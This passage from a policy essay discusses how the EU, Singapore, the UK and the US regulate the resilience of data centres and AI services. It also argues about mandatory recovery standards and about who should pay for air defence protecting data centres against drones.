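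Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some were late. The Dutch version took effect only on August 15, 2026, and covers about 8,100 organizations as well as government bodies, according to The Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In the digital sectors, an outage of 20 or 30 minutes can be enough to require a report. ChatGPT's overload in July 2026 lasted 40 minutes, though it did not affect every user.

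A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and their technology suppliers since January 2025. European supervisors can inspect suppliers they consider critical to finance and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can ultimately make banks stop using it. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, so supervisors could examine the clouds behind a bank's chatbot more easily than the company that runs the model.

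Singapore will require licences for about two thirds of its 70 data centers under a Digital Infrastructure Bill that its parliament passed on October 7, 2026. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore.

The main US proposal would require much less of companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify data centers that the country should treat as critical infrastructure and send Congress a strategy for defending them. The department would have to consider power lines, substations, water supplies and nearby homes. The bill imposes no duties on operators, provides no money and doesn't mention AI.

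The bill has not moved far either. In July, FastDemocracy's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) still listed its referral to a subcommittee on May 8 as the latest action. In September its sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, made it part of a package of four bills on data centers. The United States also lost one of its means of learning from failures in early 2025, when the government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key. Brackett wants Congress to restore the board with the power to demand evidence, and wants the government to require more openness about flaws in cloud services.

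### Mandatory standards

Mandatory standards directly address the problem in Kunreuther and Heal's model, because each company can invest without worrying that others won't. They also stop a careless provider from undercutting a careful one on price. The case for mandatory standards is strongest for cheap measures such as incident reports, separate credentials and regular recovery tests.

Spare accelerators are a harder case because they can cost billions. Requiring every AI service to survive the loss of two sites would waste scarce chips on people who could wait a day for an answer. In the UK debate, according to Westminster Brief, the government argued for a narrow law by saying "We regulate only where we must". That principle would support strict recovery limits for the AI that a hospital needs to treat patients and much looser ones for general chat. A site's size in megawatts is a poor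 guide to how strict its limits should be, because a small site may do the hospital's work while a large one makes videos.

Companies also worry that official reports and lists will help attackers. A public list of critical data centers would help a military planner, and spies could use a regulator's collection of undisclosed weaknesses. Hiding the buildings achieves little because their locations are usually known, as CNews pointed out when Yandex tried to conceal its sites on online maps. A regulator can publish whether companies meet the standard and keep the details confidential. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the British government also proposed in October to restrict which foreign partners could receive information under its bill.

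### Who should pay for air defence

Recovery standards cannot stop a drone, so data centers also need air defence. Suppose an air-defence unit costs $100 million a year and protects a data center, a nearby power station and a nearby town. If it reduces expected annual losses by $40 million for the data center, $30 million for the power station and $60 million for the town, it is worth buying, because the total reduction is $130 million. But none of the three would buy it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. Governments usually provide the defence themselves and fund it through taxes.

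Air defence also requires decisions that most governments would not leave to a company, such as when to fire over a city. Harding makes a similar case for intelligence. Technology companies told her that the government's warnings are often lacking in detail, inconsistent or late, and she wants the companies to have priority access to intelligence. Better warnings cost far less than interceptors and can help many companies at once.

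The supply of interceptors limits the protection any government can promise. The Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026) counts more than 4,000 data centers in the United States, which is more than any army could guard. An interceptor unit beside a data center also can't protect a distant power station, where it might prevent more harm. Some of Subramanyam's constituents live within 100 feet of a data center, and placing interceptors there could put them in more danger because air-defence equipment is itself a lawful military target.

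Public protection is also a subsidy, and some of the companies that would receive it are among the world's richest. If taxpayers cover the risk, a company has less reason to build in a safer place or pay for hardening. Building a data center underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, according to Semafor, so a 500,000-square-foot site would cost over $1 billion, excluding chips.

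The UK's Data Centre Covenant of October 28, 2026 offers selected "strategic" data centers help in getting grid power sooner in exchange for meeting five tests, as The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains. The security test includes secure computing for public services, sharing information with the government and cyber protection above the ordinary standard. The government has yet to define "strategic", so it isn't clear which AI companies would benefit.

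Governments could apply the same principle to air defence by charging a data center for the protection it receives. In the example above, the data center accounts for $40 million of the $130 million in avoided losses, so its share of the $100 million cost would be about $31 million. Taxpayers would still pay for protecting the town. Estimating those shares would be difficult, and a data center's owner would have an incentive to understate its potential losses. Where insurers still offer cover, the government could use their premiums as a measure that the owner can't simply invent.
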